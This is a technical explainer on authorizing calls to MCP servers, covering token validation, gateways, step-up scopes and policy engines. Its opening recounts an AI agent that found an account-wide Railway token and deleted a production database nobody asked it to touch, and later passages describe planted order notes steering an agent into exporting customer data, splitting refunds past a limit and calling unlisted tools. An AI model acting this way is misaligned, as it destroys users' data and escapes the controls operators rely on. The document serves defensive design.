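Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, confirmed the main facts. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the company's account. The agent found a Railway API token on the user's machine and sent an ordinary request to delete the production volume, which stored the database, though nobody had told it to delete a database. Railway's API accepted the request because the token was valid, just as it would have accepted one from a person's script.

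The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway also offered tokens for a single project, but Abdelwahab acknowledges that the company's process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious.

Railway already had a safeguard against accidental deletion. A user who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo it, but the API deleted the volume immediately. The safeguard therefore failed the first condition of the reference monitor test. An agent is more likely than a person to use the API, since it can call an API as easily as it can use a website.

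Accounts of the backups differ. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent also deleted the volume's backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion made them look unavailable in Railway's interface, and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway's first messages suggested the data was lost. Railway later recovered it and says the customer has all of it back.

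Railway then changed its API so that deletions wait 48 hours there too, and it also delays the deletion of backups. It promised to review how it presents the different tokens. Abdelwahab says that this issue "can't happen moving forward", which is fair for the deletion of a volume, but data can be lost in other ways. A user later reported in *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, a post on Railway's support forum, that an agent had overwritten a production database by connecting a new application to it. A delay on deletions would not have helped in that case. Nobody appears to have verified the report independently.

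Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's remote MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens, keeps none on disk and lets users choose which projects a client can reach. These are improvements, but if a user leaves an old account-wide token on the laptop, an agent can still find it and call the API without going through the server. The agent in this case did not use MCP at all. Abdelwahab therefore goes too far when he says that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

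### What scans of exposed servers can show

Unlike a stdio server, a remote server may be reachable by strangers over the network, so some vendors recommend running the server locally. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* advises users to run the company's server for Vault, a store for passwords and keys, only on their own machine. Trend Micro prefers stdio because it opens no network port. Running the server locally reduces the threat from outsiders, but it puts the server's credentials back on the agent's machine. An operator concerned about both threats can run the server remotely, require a valid token and accept connections only from the company's network.

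Several firms have searched the internet for servers without such protection. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports 12,520 reachable MCP services at 8,758 internet addresses on 28 April 2026. Censys' scanner opened an MCP connection to each service and asked for its lists of tools, resources and prompts. Of these services, 11,379 had at least one tool, and about 90 had a tool with a name like `run_command`. Another 356 appeared, from their tool names, to handle e-commerce tasks such as orders and stock.

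Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* describes a 2025 scan in which Knostic found 1,862 MCP servers. Knostic searched Shodan, an index of internet-connected devices, for signs of MCP and then tested possible servers with a connection request. Researchers checked 119 of the servers by hand, and all of them returned their tool lists without authentication. Errico and colleagues' figure of more than 1,800 servers without authentication comes from this scan, although only those 119 were checked manually.

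Neither firm called a tool. Knostic stopped at `tools/list` because a real call could have cost the owner money or changed data. The scans prove that a stranger could read the tool lists, but not that the tools work or reach real data. A server might also give its list to anyone but still require a credential for each call. Censys found a server called "prod-corp-mcp-server" on 18 machines. It appeared to offer API keys, but Censys concluded that it was probably a decoy.

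The scans are also weak evidence of what proportion of all MCP servers is insecure. They cannot find servers on private networks, and Knostic looked for servers that answered without credentials, which partly explains Goldberg's statement that none of the servers were secure.

Other counts vary widely:

- Trend Micro's *Update on Exposed MCP Servers* reports 492 exposed servers in July 2025 and 1,467 a few months later.
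- The security firm Bitsight found roughly 1,000 in December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025).
- Censys had more than 21,000 in its dataset by 6 May 2026, twelve days after it started collecting.

These figures aren't a reliable measure of growth, because each firm searched differently and Censys was still extending its coverage. The July 2026 revision removed the opening exchange that Censys and Knostic used to find servers, so future scans will need a different method for servers that support only the new version.

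A server can be exposed without being attacked. GreyNoise, a firm that monitors hostile internet traffic, set up decoy MCP servers, including one that required a key and one with a key deliberately left in view. According to mbgsec's *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (2025), the firm observed no attacks specific to MCP. That result is almost a year old, and attackers now have many more servers to find.

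### Checks in the gateway or in each server

The shop may eventually run several MCP servers, perhaps for orders, stock and deliveries. It could put its checks in each server or in a gateway that receives every call first. The July revision makes a gateway simpler to run because the duplicated headers replace the deep traffic inspection that remote deployments previously needed, according to Model Context Protocol (2026).

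Consistency is the main argument for a gateway. Three teams that each write their own checks will probably make different mistakes, and the shop may be unable to change a server it bought from another company. A gateway can apply the same token rules and rate limits to every server and keep one log. The MCP project seems to favour checks on the path between client and server. Its Security Interest Group's page describes interceptors, which examine messages on that path, as the primary enforcement point for runtime security decisions.

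A gateway usually has much less information about the shop's business, however. It receives an order number and the amount £38.50, but not what the kettle cost, whether the shop has already refunded it, or whether the order belongs to the worker's friend. The order server can look all of this up. The shop could give the gateway access to the database, but then the shop would have to maintain the same rules in two places, and the gateway would become larger and harder to verify.

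A gateway is also a single point of failure, because every agent loses access to every server if it stops working. If the shop configures it to let calls through during a fault, an attacker can try to overload it to bypass its checks. An intruder who takes over the gateway may also obtain every credential it stores. The Coalition for Secure AI describes the same concentration of risk in MCP servers.

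The most serious weakness of a gateway is that an agent may be able to bypass it. If the order server has its own network address and accepts calls from anyone with a valid token, an agent that learns the address can call it directly. The shop has to make the server reject connections that do not come from the gateway, and the server should still check who each call is made for. A gateway on the worker's laptop cannot ensure that calls pass through it, because an agent with a shell can change the configuration that sends them there. Even a well-placed gateway would not have stopped the deletion at PocketOS, because the agent called the provider's API directly.

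No published study seems to measure whether gateways or checks inside servers stop more harmful calls, so the choice rests on how the two designs work. Rules that need no knowledge of the shop's business, such as a limit on calls per minute, suit a gateway. The order server should decide whether a particular refund is allowed, since it has the order's history and is the last program to handle the call before the money moves. If the order server is the shop's only MCP server, a gateway offers little benefit and adds another system to maintain.

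## Establishing who is calling

The order server must determine on whose authority a call is made before it can apply its £200 limit or any other rule. Only the access token in the request can establish this.

MCP uses tokens from OAuth, a standard that lets a person give an application limited access to a service without giving it their password. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) assigns the roles. The order server is a resource server, which protects data and actions and accepts tokens for them. SupportDesk is the OAuth client. An authorization server (the "issuer" from here on, to avoid confusion with the MCP server) logs the worker in and issues the tokens. The shop can run the issuer itself or use an identity company's service. Either way, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains, the MCP server has to validate each token and enforce its own policy.

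All of this remains optional in MCP, and under the specification, stdio servers should take credentials from their environment instead. An order server on a worker's laptop would therefore receive no token with a call and would use whatever credential it found at startup, regardless of which program started it.

### From the first refusal to an accepted call

Suppose a worker connects SupportDesk to the remote order server for the first time. SupportDesk has no token yet, so the server refuses its first request:

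```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer resource_metadata="https://orders.shop.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp",
                         scope="orders:read"
```

Status 401 means that the server needs a valid token. The reply also tells the client where to find instructions for getting one and which scope to request. The exchange then continues:

1. SupportDesk downloads the document at that address, which names the shop's issuer. It then downloads the issuer's own metadata to find the login and token addresses.
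2. SupportDesk identifies itself to the issuer with a client ID.
3. SupportDesk generates a random secret and opens the issuer's login page in the worker's browser. The link contains a hash of the secret (a fingerprint that does not reveal it) and a `resource` parameter with the order server's address.
4. The worker logs in and approves the access. The issuer sends the browser back to SupportDesk with a short-lived code.
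5. SupportDesk sends the issuer the code, the secret and the `resource` parameter. The issuer checks the secret against the hash and returns an access token. It may add a refresh token, which SupportDesk can exchange for new access tokens later.
6. SupportDesk repeats its request with the access token in the `Authorization` header. The order server validates the token and carries out the call.

SupportDesk must include the token in every later request. The secret is part of PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), which stops another program from redeeming a code it has intercepted.

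A host that connects to many servers also deals with many issuers, one of which an attacker may control. In a mix-up attack, the attacker tricks the client into sending them a code that an honest issuer created. Model Context Protocol describes these attacks as more common in MCP because a single client often uses many servers. Under the July 2026 revision, a client must compare the issuer's name in the login reply with the issuer it meant to use. However, including the name is only a SHOULD for issuers, and a client may proceed without it if the issuer has not advertised that it sends one.

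The order server cannot verify that the client made these checks. If the client skipped one and an attacker obtained a token as a result, that token would look genuine.

### How the server validates a token

OAuth leaves the format of the token to the issuer. Many issuers use a JSON Web Token (JWT), which is a set of statements, called claims, with a digital signature. The worker's token might contain these claims:

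```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "sub": "staff-217",
  "aud": "https://orders.shop.example/mcp",
  "client_id": "https://supportdesk.example/client.json",
  "scope": "orders:read orders:refund",
  "iat": 1791367200,
  "exp": 1791368100
}
```

The order server should make six checks and stop at the first failure:

1. Signature. The server verifies the signature with the issuer's public key. This stops a caller who writes a token by hand, or who changes `staff-217` in a real token to a manager's number. If the token is a random string with no readable claims, the server asks the issuer about it instead, which OAuth calls introspection.
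2. Issuer. The server compares `iss` with the issuer in its own settings. This stops an attacker who sets up another issuer and signs a token for `staff-217`. The server must also get the public key from the issuer in its settings, because an address inside the token could lead to the attacker's key.
3. Expiry. The server compares `exp` with the current time. This stops someone who finds an old token in a log or backup. A thief can still use a fresh token until it expires, which here is 15 minutes after issue.
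4. Audience. The server compares `aud` with its own address. This stops another service from taking a token that the worker sent it and using it on the order server.
5. Subject. The server looks up `sub` in its staff records and uses that account for the rest of the call. This stops an agent from acting as a manager by putting the manager's number in an argument. It also catches a worker who has left the company.
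6. Scopes. The server checks that the token's scopes cover the tool. This stops a client with only `orders:read` from issuing refunds.

An invalid or expired token gets another 401. Insufficient scope gets status 403, and the client can then ask the user for more access.

The user ID also protects handles. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends taking this ID from the verified token and storing data under the ID and the handle together. An attacker who guesses the handle of a colleague's half-finished export would then be unable to retrieve it.

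A server can verify a token's signature without contacting the issuer, but it will accept a revoked token until the token expires. Introspection detects the revocation immediately, but it adds a request to the issuer and makes the order server depend on the issuer being available. If the issuer supports both, the shop could verify signatures for searches and use introspection before a refund.

The audience check depends on how the issuer handles the `resource` parameter. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* notes that this parameter binds a token to one server only when the issuer supports it. An issuer that ignores it might give every token the same general audience, such as the shop's name. A server that accepted this audience would also accept tokens meant for the shop's other servers. The shop can test for this by requesting tokens for two servers and comparing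 their `aud` claims.

### How MCP authorization developed

The July 2026 revision is the fifth release of the specification, according to Anthropic. Most of what the order server checks dates from the June 2025 revision, which Descope's *What the July 2026 MCP Revision Means for Identity* (2026) calls an authorization overhaul. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* reports that the June 2025 revision made the `resource` parameter mandatory. The requirement to check audiences therefore predates the July 2026 revision, as *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook* also points out.

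| Revision | Main change to authorization | Effect on the server |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | No authorization framework | Operators design their own checks |
| March 2025 | First optional framework, based on OAuth 2.1 | The MCP server also acts as the issuer, or relies on another service for logins |
| June 2025 | The MCP server becomes a resource server, and clients must say which server a token is for | The server validates tokens from a separate issuer and checks their audience |
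| November 2025 | Client ID Metadata Documents become the recommended way for unfamiliar clients to identify themselves | The client ID can be a web address |
| July 2026 | Clients check the issuer's name and keep separate credentials for each issuer | Codes are harder to divert, but the server's own checks stay the same |

### Forwarding the caller's token

An order server often calls another service, such as the payment provider, and that service wants a token too. Suppose the provider lets shop staff log in and issues them tokens for its own API. A developer might save some work by forwarding one of those tokens:

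1. SupportDesk calls `refund_order` for £38.50 and sends a token whose audience is the payment provider.
2. The order server skips the audience check, applies the £200 limit and forwards the token to the provider.
3. The provider recognises its own token and pays.

The refund succeeds, so the developer may see no problem. But the laptop now holds a token that the payment provider accepts. If the order server refuses a £380 refund for the espresso machine, the agent can bypass the limit by sending that token directly to the provider. A thief could also steal a provider token from an unrelated application and use it on the order server.

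Model Context Protocol calls this token passthrough and forbids it. It also warns that passthrough makes incidents harder to investigate, because the provider's logs may not show that the request came through the order server.

The specification requires a separate token for the upstream service. SupportDesk sends a token for the order server, which validates it and applies the limit. The order server then calls the provider with a token that the provider issued to the order server. If the agent sends SupportDesk's token to the provider, the provider rejects it.

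The order server uses the same upstream token for all staff, so the provider may be unable to tell which worker requested a refund. The order server therefore has to check the worker's permissions before each upstream call.

### A confused deputy at login

A server with its own authority can become a confused deputy, a program that is led to use its authority for someone who lacks it. This can happen during login if the MCP server is a proxy for another company's API.

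Suppose the shop runs a delivery server that connects agents to a courier's API. The courier recognises the delivery server under one fixed client ID, whichever MCP client is behind it. The delivery server lets any MCP client register automatically and issues its own tokens. Model Context Protocol describes an attack that would go like this:

1. A worker connects SupportDesk to the delivery server. The courier asks the worker to approve the delivery server, and then stores a cookie in the browser so that it won't have to ask again.
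2. An attacker registers a client with the delivery server and gives `attacker.example` as the address for login codes.
3. The attacker sends the worker a link that starts a login for this new client, and the worker clicks it.
4. The courier sees the cookie and skips its approval page. It sends a code to the delivery server.
5. The delivery server exchanges the courier's code for a courier token. It then creates its own login code and sends it to `attacker.example`.
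6. The attacker exchanges that code for a delivery server token and can act as the worker.

The token passes all six checks because the delivery server issued it for its own use and in the name of a real worker. PKCE doesn't help either, since the attacker started the login and knows the secret.

The delivery server can prevent the attack by showing its own approval page before it sends the worker to the courier. The page must name the client, list the courier permissions it is requesting and show where the login code will go. The server must record the decision for that user and that client, so approval of SupportDesk does not cover the attacker's client. It must also wait for approval before it sets the cookie that tracks the login, or an attacker could craft a link that skips the page.

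The specification states this rule for clients that register automatically. Operators should also apply it to clients that use Client ID Metadata Documents, because an attacker can publish such a document as easily as register a client.

### What a valid token leaves open

A token that passes every check shows that the issuer created it for the order server after a principal, such as the worker, granted a client some access. The worker may have given this approval weeks ago, because a refresh token lets SupportDesk renew its access without opening the browser again. The token does not tell the server:

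- which model is running, since SupportDesk's developer can replace the model without changing the token;
- whether the worker wants this call, since they approved access to orders in general and may not know about the refund on order 10482;
- whether someone has steered the agent, since an instruction in an order note leaves the token unchanged.

A bearer token does not even prove that SupportDesk sent the request, since the `client_id` claim names only the client that obtained the token.

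### How far a client ID identifies the client

A client can get its ID in three ways. One is for the shop to register SupportDesk in advance, which is the first choice in the Model Context Protocol's order of preference. Another is Dynamic Client Registration, which the July 2026 revision deprecates, where a client registers itself automatically and supplies its own name.

The third way is a Client ID Metadata Document. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) calls this the most common choice when the client and server have no prior relationship. The client ID is a web address, such as `https://supportdesk.example/client.json`, where SupportDesk's developer publishes the client's name and the addresses that may receive its login codes. The issuer downloads the document and sends codes only to those addresses. In the words of the Model Context Protocol proposal for this method,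 trust "flows from the client's domain".

The method works best for a host that runs on its developer's web servers. An impostor can copy SupportDesk's client ID but won't receive the login code, because the issuer sends it to SupportDesk's website.

The protection is weaker for a desktop program, which usually receives its code at `localhost`, an address that means "this computer". Another program on the same computer can present SupportDesk's client ID and wait for the code at a `localhost` address. Model Context Protocol says that these documents cannot prevent such impersonation by themselves. It requires issuers to show the user where the code will go and recommends an extra warning if `localhost` is the only option. Neither measure helps much if the genuine program also uses `localhost`, because the user would see the same message for either program.

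The shop's issuer can limit access to clients from domains it trusts. A script on the laptop could still get past this check by copying the ID of an approved desktop client, and the check doesn't show which model or instructions the genuine client uses. The issuer also needs protection, because an attacker could submit an internal address as a client ID and get the issuer to send a request there.

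### Access managed by the employer

The standard login flow suits a worker who connects SupportDesk to one server. Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledged in August that the flow poorly suits agents that run in the cloud for an absent user or pass part of their authority to other agents. For these agents, existing servers often rely on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens, according to the Model Context Protocol roadmap.

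Enterprise-managed authorization lets an employer decide centrally who can use which servers. The worker signs in to SupportDesk through the employer's identity provider, the service that manages staff logins. The identity provider checks the employer's policy and gives SupportDesk a signed statement about the worker. SupportDesk sends this statement to the shop's issuer, which returns an access token for the order server without showing the worker an approval page.

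Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (2026) declared this extension stable on 18 June. Okta was the first supported identity provider, and Claude and Visual Studio Code supported the extension as clients. The first servers listed included those of Asana, Atlassian, Figma and Linear, though Atlassian describes its own support as a private beta.

The format of the signed statement is less settled. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) defines it. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has adopted this draft, but it is not yet a standard. The statement names the user, the client and the one issuer that may accept it. That issuer can still refuse the request or grant fewer scopes.

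The extension gives the order server more assurance that the employer approved both the worker and the client, and the employer can withdraw that approval in one place. But the resulting token does not have to identify the agent, and the worker may never have approved access to this particular server. Operators also need to check who signed the statement, because Anthropic says either the customer's identity provider or Claude can issue it. If Claude issues it, the shop relies on the host's developer to identify the user.

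### Tokens that name the agent

A log entry saying that `staff-217` refunded sixty orders does not show whether the worker or an agent did it. OAuth's token exchange standard, RFC 8693, lets a client exchange one token for another and defines an `act` claim for the party that is acting:

```json
{
  "sub": "staff-217",
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent-3" },
  "aud": "https://orders.shop.example/mcp"
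}
```

The order server can now log the agent separately, give it a lower refund limit than the worker, or block it without blocking the worker. If the agent passes work to a second agent, an issuer can record the chain by placing one `act` claim inside another.

RFC 8693 is a finished standard, but its use in MCP is still on the project's roadmap. *OAuth Actor Profile* (2026) says there is "no single, interoperable way" to state that one party is using another's authority, and proposes a common format. It is an individual draft that no working group has adopted, and the March version was set to expire on 2 October 2026. An organization that wants to use `act` claims today has to agree with its token issuer on what they mean and test each client.

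The `act` claim is also only as reliable as the issuer's ability to recognise the agent. In a desktop host, the worker and the agent use the same client and login, so the issuer may give both an ordinary token with no `act` claim. An order server should not treat a missing `act` claim as proof that a person made the call.

*OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025) proposed a `requested_actor` parameter to identify the agent in the login request. The issuer could then have identified the agent before creating a token, but the draft has expired.

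### Tokens tied to a key

A sender-constrained token works only for a client that holds a particular private key. In one method, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), the client creates a pair of keys, and the issuer puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. The client signs a short proof for each request with its private key, and the server checks the proof against the fingerprint.

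DPoP also protects the order server from a thief who has copied only the token, which none of the six checks does. It is already an OAuth standard, but its MCP specification is unfinished. The Model Context Protocol roadmap includes plans to complete the specification and encourage adoption.

DPoP does not limit what the rightful client does. If an order note leads the support agent to call `export_customers`, SupportDesk will sign the proof as usual. An agent with a shell may also be able to read the private key if SupportDesk keeps it in an ordinary file. The proof covers the HTTP method and web address but not the body, and every MCP tool call is a POST request to the same address. The signature therefore doesn't show which tool or arguments the client chose.

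### Drafts on agent identity

Other work would give each agent its own identity. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies existing standards for identifying software to AI agents and does not define a new protocol. An IETF working group on workload identity has adopted the document and continues it under a new name.

SecureW2's *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates* reports that the March version calls static API keys "an antipattern for agent identity" and gives each agent exactly one identifier. The document is still a draft, so the headline overstates its authority. If hosts adopted the approach, the order server could recognise the same agent across calls without relying on `clientInfo`.

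MCP's maintainers are also working on workload identity federation, in which the platform that runs a program confirms the program's identity. A cloud agent could then call the order server without a stored API key, and the server could identify the workload calling it. However, the platform can confirm a program's identity without any record of what the program's model has read.

*AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, an individual draft by Liu, Zhu and colleagues (July 2026), combines several OAuth extensions to cover chains of agents and evidence of the user's consent. This evidence could help the order server determine what a worker had approved, beyond the scopes in the token.

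The Model Context Protocol roadmap mentions a way to attest that a human is present, which would help servers distinguish interactive clients from unattended agents. The maintainers list it as a topic under discussion, not as planned work for the next release.

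## Deciding whether a single call is allowed

Once the order server knows on whose authority a call arrives, it has to decide whether to carry the call out. It should do so only if four statements are all true:

1. The token is valid.
2. The token's scopes cover this tool with these arguments.
3. The principal may touch this object, for example order 10482.
4. The shop's policy permits the action now.

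The rule is allow = T ∧ S ∧ O ∧ P, so the server refuses the call if any of the four statements is false. If it cannot evaluate a statement, for example because the staff database is down, it should treat that statement as false.

Security engineers call the second statement tool-level authorization and the third object-level authorization. Many servers check nothing beyond the second. Model Context Protocol lists it as a common mistake in scope design to treat the scopes in a token as sufficient "without server-side authorization logic". The mistake is understandable, because general-purpose software can check a scope without any information about the shop. SamMorrowDrums (2026), in *feat(server): OAuth scope challenge support (step-up auth)*, proposed building that check into an MCP SDK. Developers would declare the scopes each tool needs, and the SDK would compare them with the token before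 the tool runs. Such a feature can check the second statement for every tool, but the third and fourth depend on the shop's own records and rules.

### Three calls to the order server

Suppose the shop also lets customers connect their own assistants to the order server. A customer's token has the customer's account number as its subject and `orders:read` as its scope. Customers may read the orders they placed. Support workers may read any order and refund up to £200.

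| Call | Scopes | Object | Policy | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer `cust-88` reads order 10482, which they placed | `orders:read` is enough | The order is theirs | Permitted | The order |
| Customer `cust-88` reads order 10483, which someone else placed | `orders:read` is enough | The order is not theirs | Not checked | "No order 10483 found" |
| Worker `staff-217` refunds £380 on order 10517 | `orders:refund` is enough | Staff may refund any order | Above £200 | "Refunds above £200 need a supervisor" |

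All three tokens are valid. The second call also has the right scope, since the customer is allowed to read orders. It is wrong only because order 10483 doesn't belong to that customer. An agent could send this request without being malicious, by miscopying one digit.

The safest place for the ownership rule is inside the database query:

```sql
SELECT order_id, placed_on, status, total
FROM orders
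WHERE order_id = :order_id       -- from the tool call
  AND customer_id = :subject     -- from the verified token
```

This query returns the order only if it belongs to the customer. Fetching the order first and then checking its owner would also work, but someone writing a new tool could forget the check. As with staff accounts, the customer number has to come from the token, never from an argument.

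The server then replies with a tool execution error:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 12,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [{ "type": "text", "text": "No order 10483 found" }],
    "isError": true
  }
}
```

The server should return the same text whether an order doesn't exist or belongs to another customer. Otherwise, an agent could try many order numbers and learn which orders exist. The server can log the real reason for the shop's developers.

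The refusal of the £380 refund is also a tool execution error, which is how servers report business logic errors in Model Context Protocol. A 403 would be a poor choice because a client may respond by asking for more scopes, and no scope would allow a refund above the £200 limit. An error that states only the limit could lead the model to split the refund in two. Adding that a supervisor has to approve larger refunds gives the model a legitimate next step, but only a limit on total refunds will stop the split.

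### Hiding a tool does not forbid calling it

A server that leaves `refund_order` out of a trainee's tool list makes the call less likely, because the trainee's model has no description of the tool. But a model that has been given `read_order` and `search_orders` could easily guess the name `refund_order`. tianpan.co's *The MCP Tool List Grew Mid-Session and Your Agent Called a Tool* (2026) describes an agent that called a tool nobody had told it about, and a server that executed the call. This is one unverified anecdote on a personal blog, but the mechanism is plausible.

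Some servers used the tool list to control access, listing a tool only once the agent was allowed to call it. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of a database server that listed its query tools only after the agent had called `connect_database`. The July 2026 revision of MCP no longer allows a tool list to vary between connections or to change as a side effect of other requests on the same connection.

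A version of the order server built on the old pattern might have had a `verify_customer` tool, which checked a caller's postcode and then added `refund_order` to that session's list. If `refund_order` itself never looked for the verification, the missing list entry was the only barrier. Under the new rule the shop lists `refund_order` from the start and gives it another argument:

1. The agent calls `verify_customer` with the order number and postcode. The server returns a handle, such as `ver_7k2m`.
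2. The agent calls `refund_order` with the order number, the amount and `ver_7k2m`.
3. The server checks that it issued this handle to this worker, for this order, and that the handle hasn't expired.

The new design is stricter because the server now checks the verification on the call that moves the money, whether or not the agent knew about the tool beforehand.

Few servers should need much rebuilding. Alexander reports a survey of 1,000 randomly chosen open-source MCP servers, in which a language model classified each server by how it used session IDs. In 90% of them, the application never referred to the ID. Another 2.5% stored application data under it, and 0.5% tied login data to it. The survey had no category for servers that unlocked tools during a session, so it doesn't show how common that design was. It also didn't cover closed-source servers.

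Lists may still differ by token, because every request carries one, and this makes caching them risky. Each list now comes with a `cacheScope` field, which controls whether shared intermediaries may store the response. If the server marks a supervisor's list of tools "public", a gateway might serve it to a trainee. The trainee's agent would then receive a list that includes `export_customers`, but it couldn't use the tool if the server checks the call.

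Filtering tools by token can also interfere with the shop's own permissions system. A client usually discovers that it needs another scope when it calls a tool and is refused. If a worker's token has only `orders:read` and the server hides `refund_order`, the model won't normally call that tool, so the client won't ask for `orders:refund`. The shop would do better to list every tool the worker's role allows, including those the current token doesn't cover, and hide the rest.

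### Asking for a missing scope

MCP calls the process of obtaining extra scopes step-up authorization. Suppose a worker's token has only `orders:read`, and the agent tries to refund the kettle on order 10482. The order server does not run the tool. It replies:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="orders:refund",
                         resource_metadata="https://orders.shop.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp",
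                         error_description="Refunds need the orders:refund permission"
```

The client continues from there:

1. SupportDesk reads the missing scope, `orders:refund`, from the reply.
2. It adds this to the scopes it has requested before, which gives `orders:read orders:refund`.
3. It sends the worker's browser to the issuer with a request for both. The worker approves, and the issuer returns a new token.
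4. SupportDesk repeats the refund with the new token. If the server keeps refusing, SupportDesk should give up after a few attempts.

The server should list every scope the operation needs in one reply. If it lists them one at a time, the worker has to go through the approval page again for each one.

Step two used to be unclear, which could trap a client in an endless loop of approval requests. In *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, Soormally tested per-tool scopes on an MCP server made by his employer, WunderGraph, using a sample client from the official TypeScript SDK. The client began with permission to read employee records. When it tried to update one, it requested the write scope and discarded the read scope. The next read failed, so it requested the read scope and discarded the write scope. This cycle kept repeating, and the browser opened for a new approval each time.

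Soormally traced this to a line that replaced the old scopes instead of merging them, but he also blamed the specification, which at the time did not make clear who should merge them. WunderGraph asked for the specification to clarify that servers name only the scopes the current operation needs, that clients merge old and new scopes, and that a server's list is authoritative only for the current request. The July 2026 revision contains all three clarifications. The Agentic AI Foundation's explanation for the merging is that an agent's task may run for a long time and need further privileges as new information turns up.

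A client may not support requests for extra scopes. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026), a Cursor user reported in February that the program offered no way to approve an extra scope while connected, so the user had to log out and start again. Operators who split permissions finely should test the clients their users have. Agents that run on their own credentials have no user to ask and may abandon the request.

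This approval, like the one at the first login, covers a kind of action rather than a single call. An agent under prompt injection can trigger the same approval page, and a worker used to approving it may approve it again.

### Why tokens grow broader

Merging has a cost. If R is the set of scopes the client has requested so far and C is the set in the server's latest refusal, the client next requests R ∪ C. A union never removes anything, so the request can only stay the same or grow. A working day might look like this:

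| Time | Task | Scope the server asks for | Scopes the client requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Look up an order | `orders:read` | `orders:read` |
| 09:40 | Refund a kettle | `orders:refund` | `orders:read orders:refund` |
| 11:15 | Export addresses for a product recall | `customers:export` | `orders:read orders:refund customers:export` |

At 15:00 the agent reads an order with a planted note and calls `export_customers`. At 09:00 this call would have triggered a 403 and an approval page, which might have made the worker suspicious, but the token now already has the scope, so the worker sees no approval page.

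If a server's first refusal doesn't name a scope, clients following the Model Context Protocol should request every scope in `scopes_supported`, a list in the server's published metadata. An order server that lists all its scopes there will issue its broadest token on the first login. The shop should list only `orders:read` and let clients request the other scopes through step-up.

Short token lifetimes give only limited protection. The worker's token expires after 15 minutes, but SupportDesk can exchange its refresh token for another, and in OAuth the replacement has the same scopes unless the client asks for fewer. The issuer has to drop `customers:export` when it renews the token so that the next export needs a new approval. Model Context Protocol allows this, since an issuer may grant only some of the scopes a client requests and servers should accept a token with fewer scopes.

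Even so, the dropped scope can return. Under the specification, a client asking for a new scope also includes the scopes it previously requested, whether or not it still holds them. The next time SupportDesk lacks any scope, it will probably request `customers:export` too, so the worker handling a £38.50 refund will also be asked to approve customer exports. To let the export permission lapse, the issuer has to refuse it in these combined requests, or at least ask about it separately.

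Another approach is to make each scope permit less. Model Context Protocol lets a server determine the required scopes from a request's arguments. The order server could require `orders:refund-small` for refunds up to £50 and `orders:refund-large` above that. It could also require a scope that covers a single order, since a server need not publish every scope it issues dynamically. The client would still accumulate these scopes, but permissions to refund orders that the shop has already refunded are of little use to an attacker. But the issuer must support such scopes, and workers would see many more approval pages.

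Scopes are also the wrong tool for checking that the user is still the same person. Before a large export, the shop may want the worker to log in again for this reason. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, points out that MCP has a standard way to request a missing scope but not a fresh login. If operators invent a special scope to force a new login, the new token carries more privilege than the old one.

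### Putting the rules in a policy engine

The shop can write its rules in the order server's code or keep them in a policy engine, a program that takes the facts of a request and returns a decision. The engine's rules are in separate files, so a reviewer can check the refund limit without reading the database code.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers one with its AgentCore gateway. The rules are in Cedar, a language for authorization policies. In the layout that AWS uses for its own refund example, the shop's limit would look like this:

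```cedar
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Orders___refund_order",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway-arn>"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("scope") &&
  principal.getTag("scope") like "*orders:refund*" &&
  context.input.amount_pence <= 20000
};
```

The first part names the kind of caller, the tool and the gateway. The second part requires the refund scope and an amount of at most £200, written in whole pence because Cedar's `<=` does not compare decimal fractions. Cedar refuses any call that no `permit` rule allows, and a `forbid` rule overrides every `permit`.

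According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, AgentCore generates the vocabulary for these rules from the gateway's list of MCP tools. It takes the caller's ID from the token's `sub` claim and exposes the other claims as tags. A rule can therefore test who is calling, with which scopes and arguments. Neither the token nor the call contains the price of the kettle or the owner of order 10483. This engine can check the second statement of the decision and part of the fourth, but the order server still has to check the third.

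Open Policy Agent, an open-source engine with its own rule language called Rego, accepts any facts sent to it as JSON. The order server can include the order's record when it requests a decision, so the rules can also check who owns the order. The server has to fetch the right record first, and an error at that step leads to a wrong decision even if the rule is correct.

Short rules can still be wrong. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a refund limit of "$500 or less", but its rule tests `amount < 500`, which refuses a refund of exactly $500. Here the mistake only blocks a refund that should be allowed, but the same mistake in a rule meant to forbid something could let a call through. A test refund of $750, like the one in an AWS tutorial, wouldn't reveal the mistake because both versions of the rule refuse it, so the shop should test its limit at £199.99, £200.00 and £200.01.

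The scope test can accept the wrong scope. AWS looks for a scope with the pattern `"*payment:process*"`, in which the asterisks match any text. In the shop's version, a token with only `orders:refund-preview` would therefore pass the test for `orders:refund`. The simplest remedy is to choose scope names so that none contains another, which also rules out using both `orders:refund` and `orders:refund-large`.

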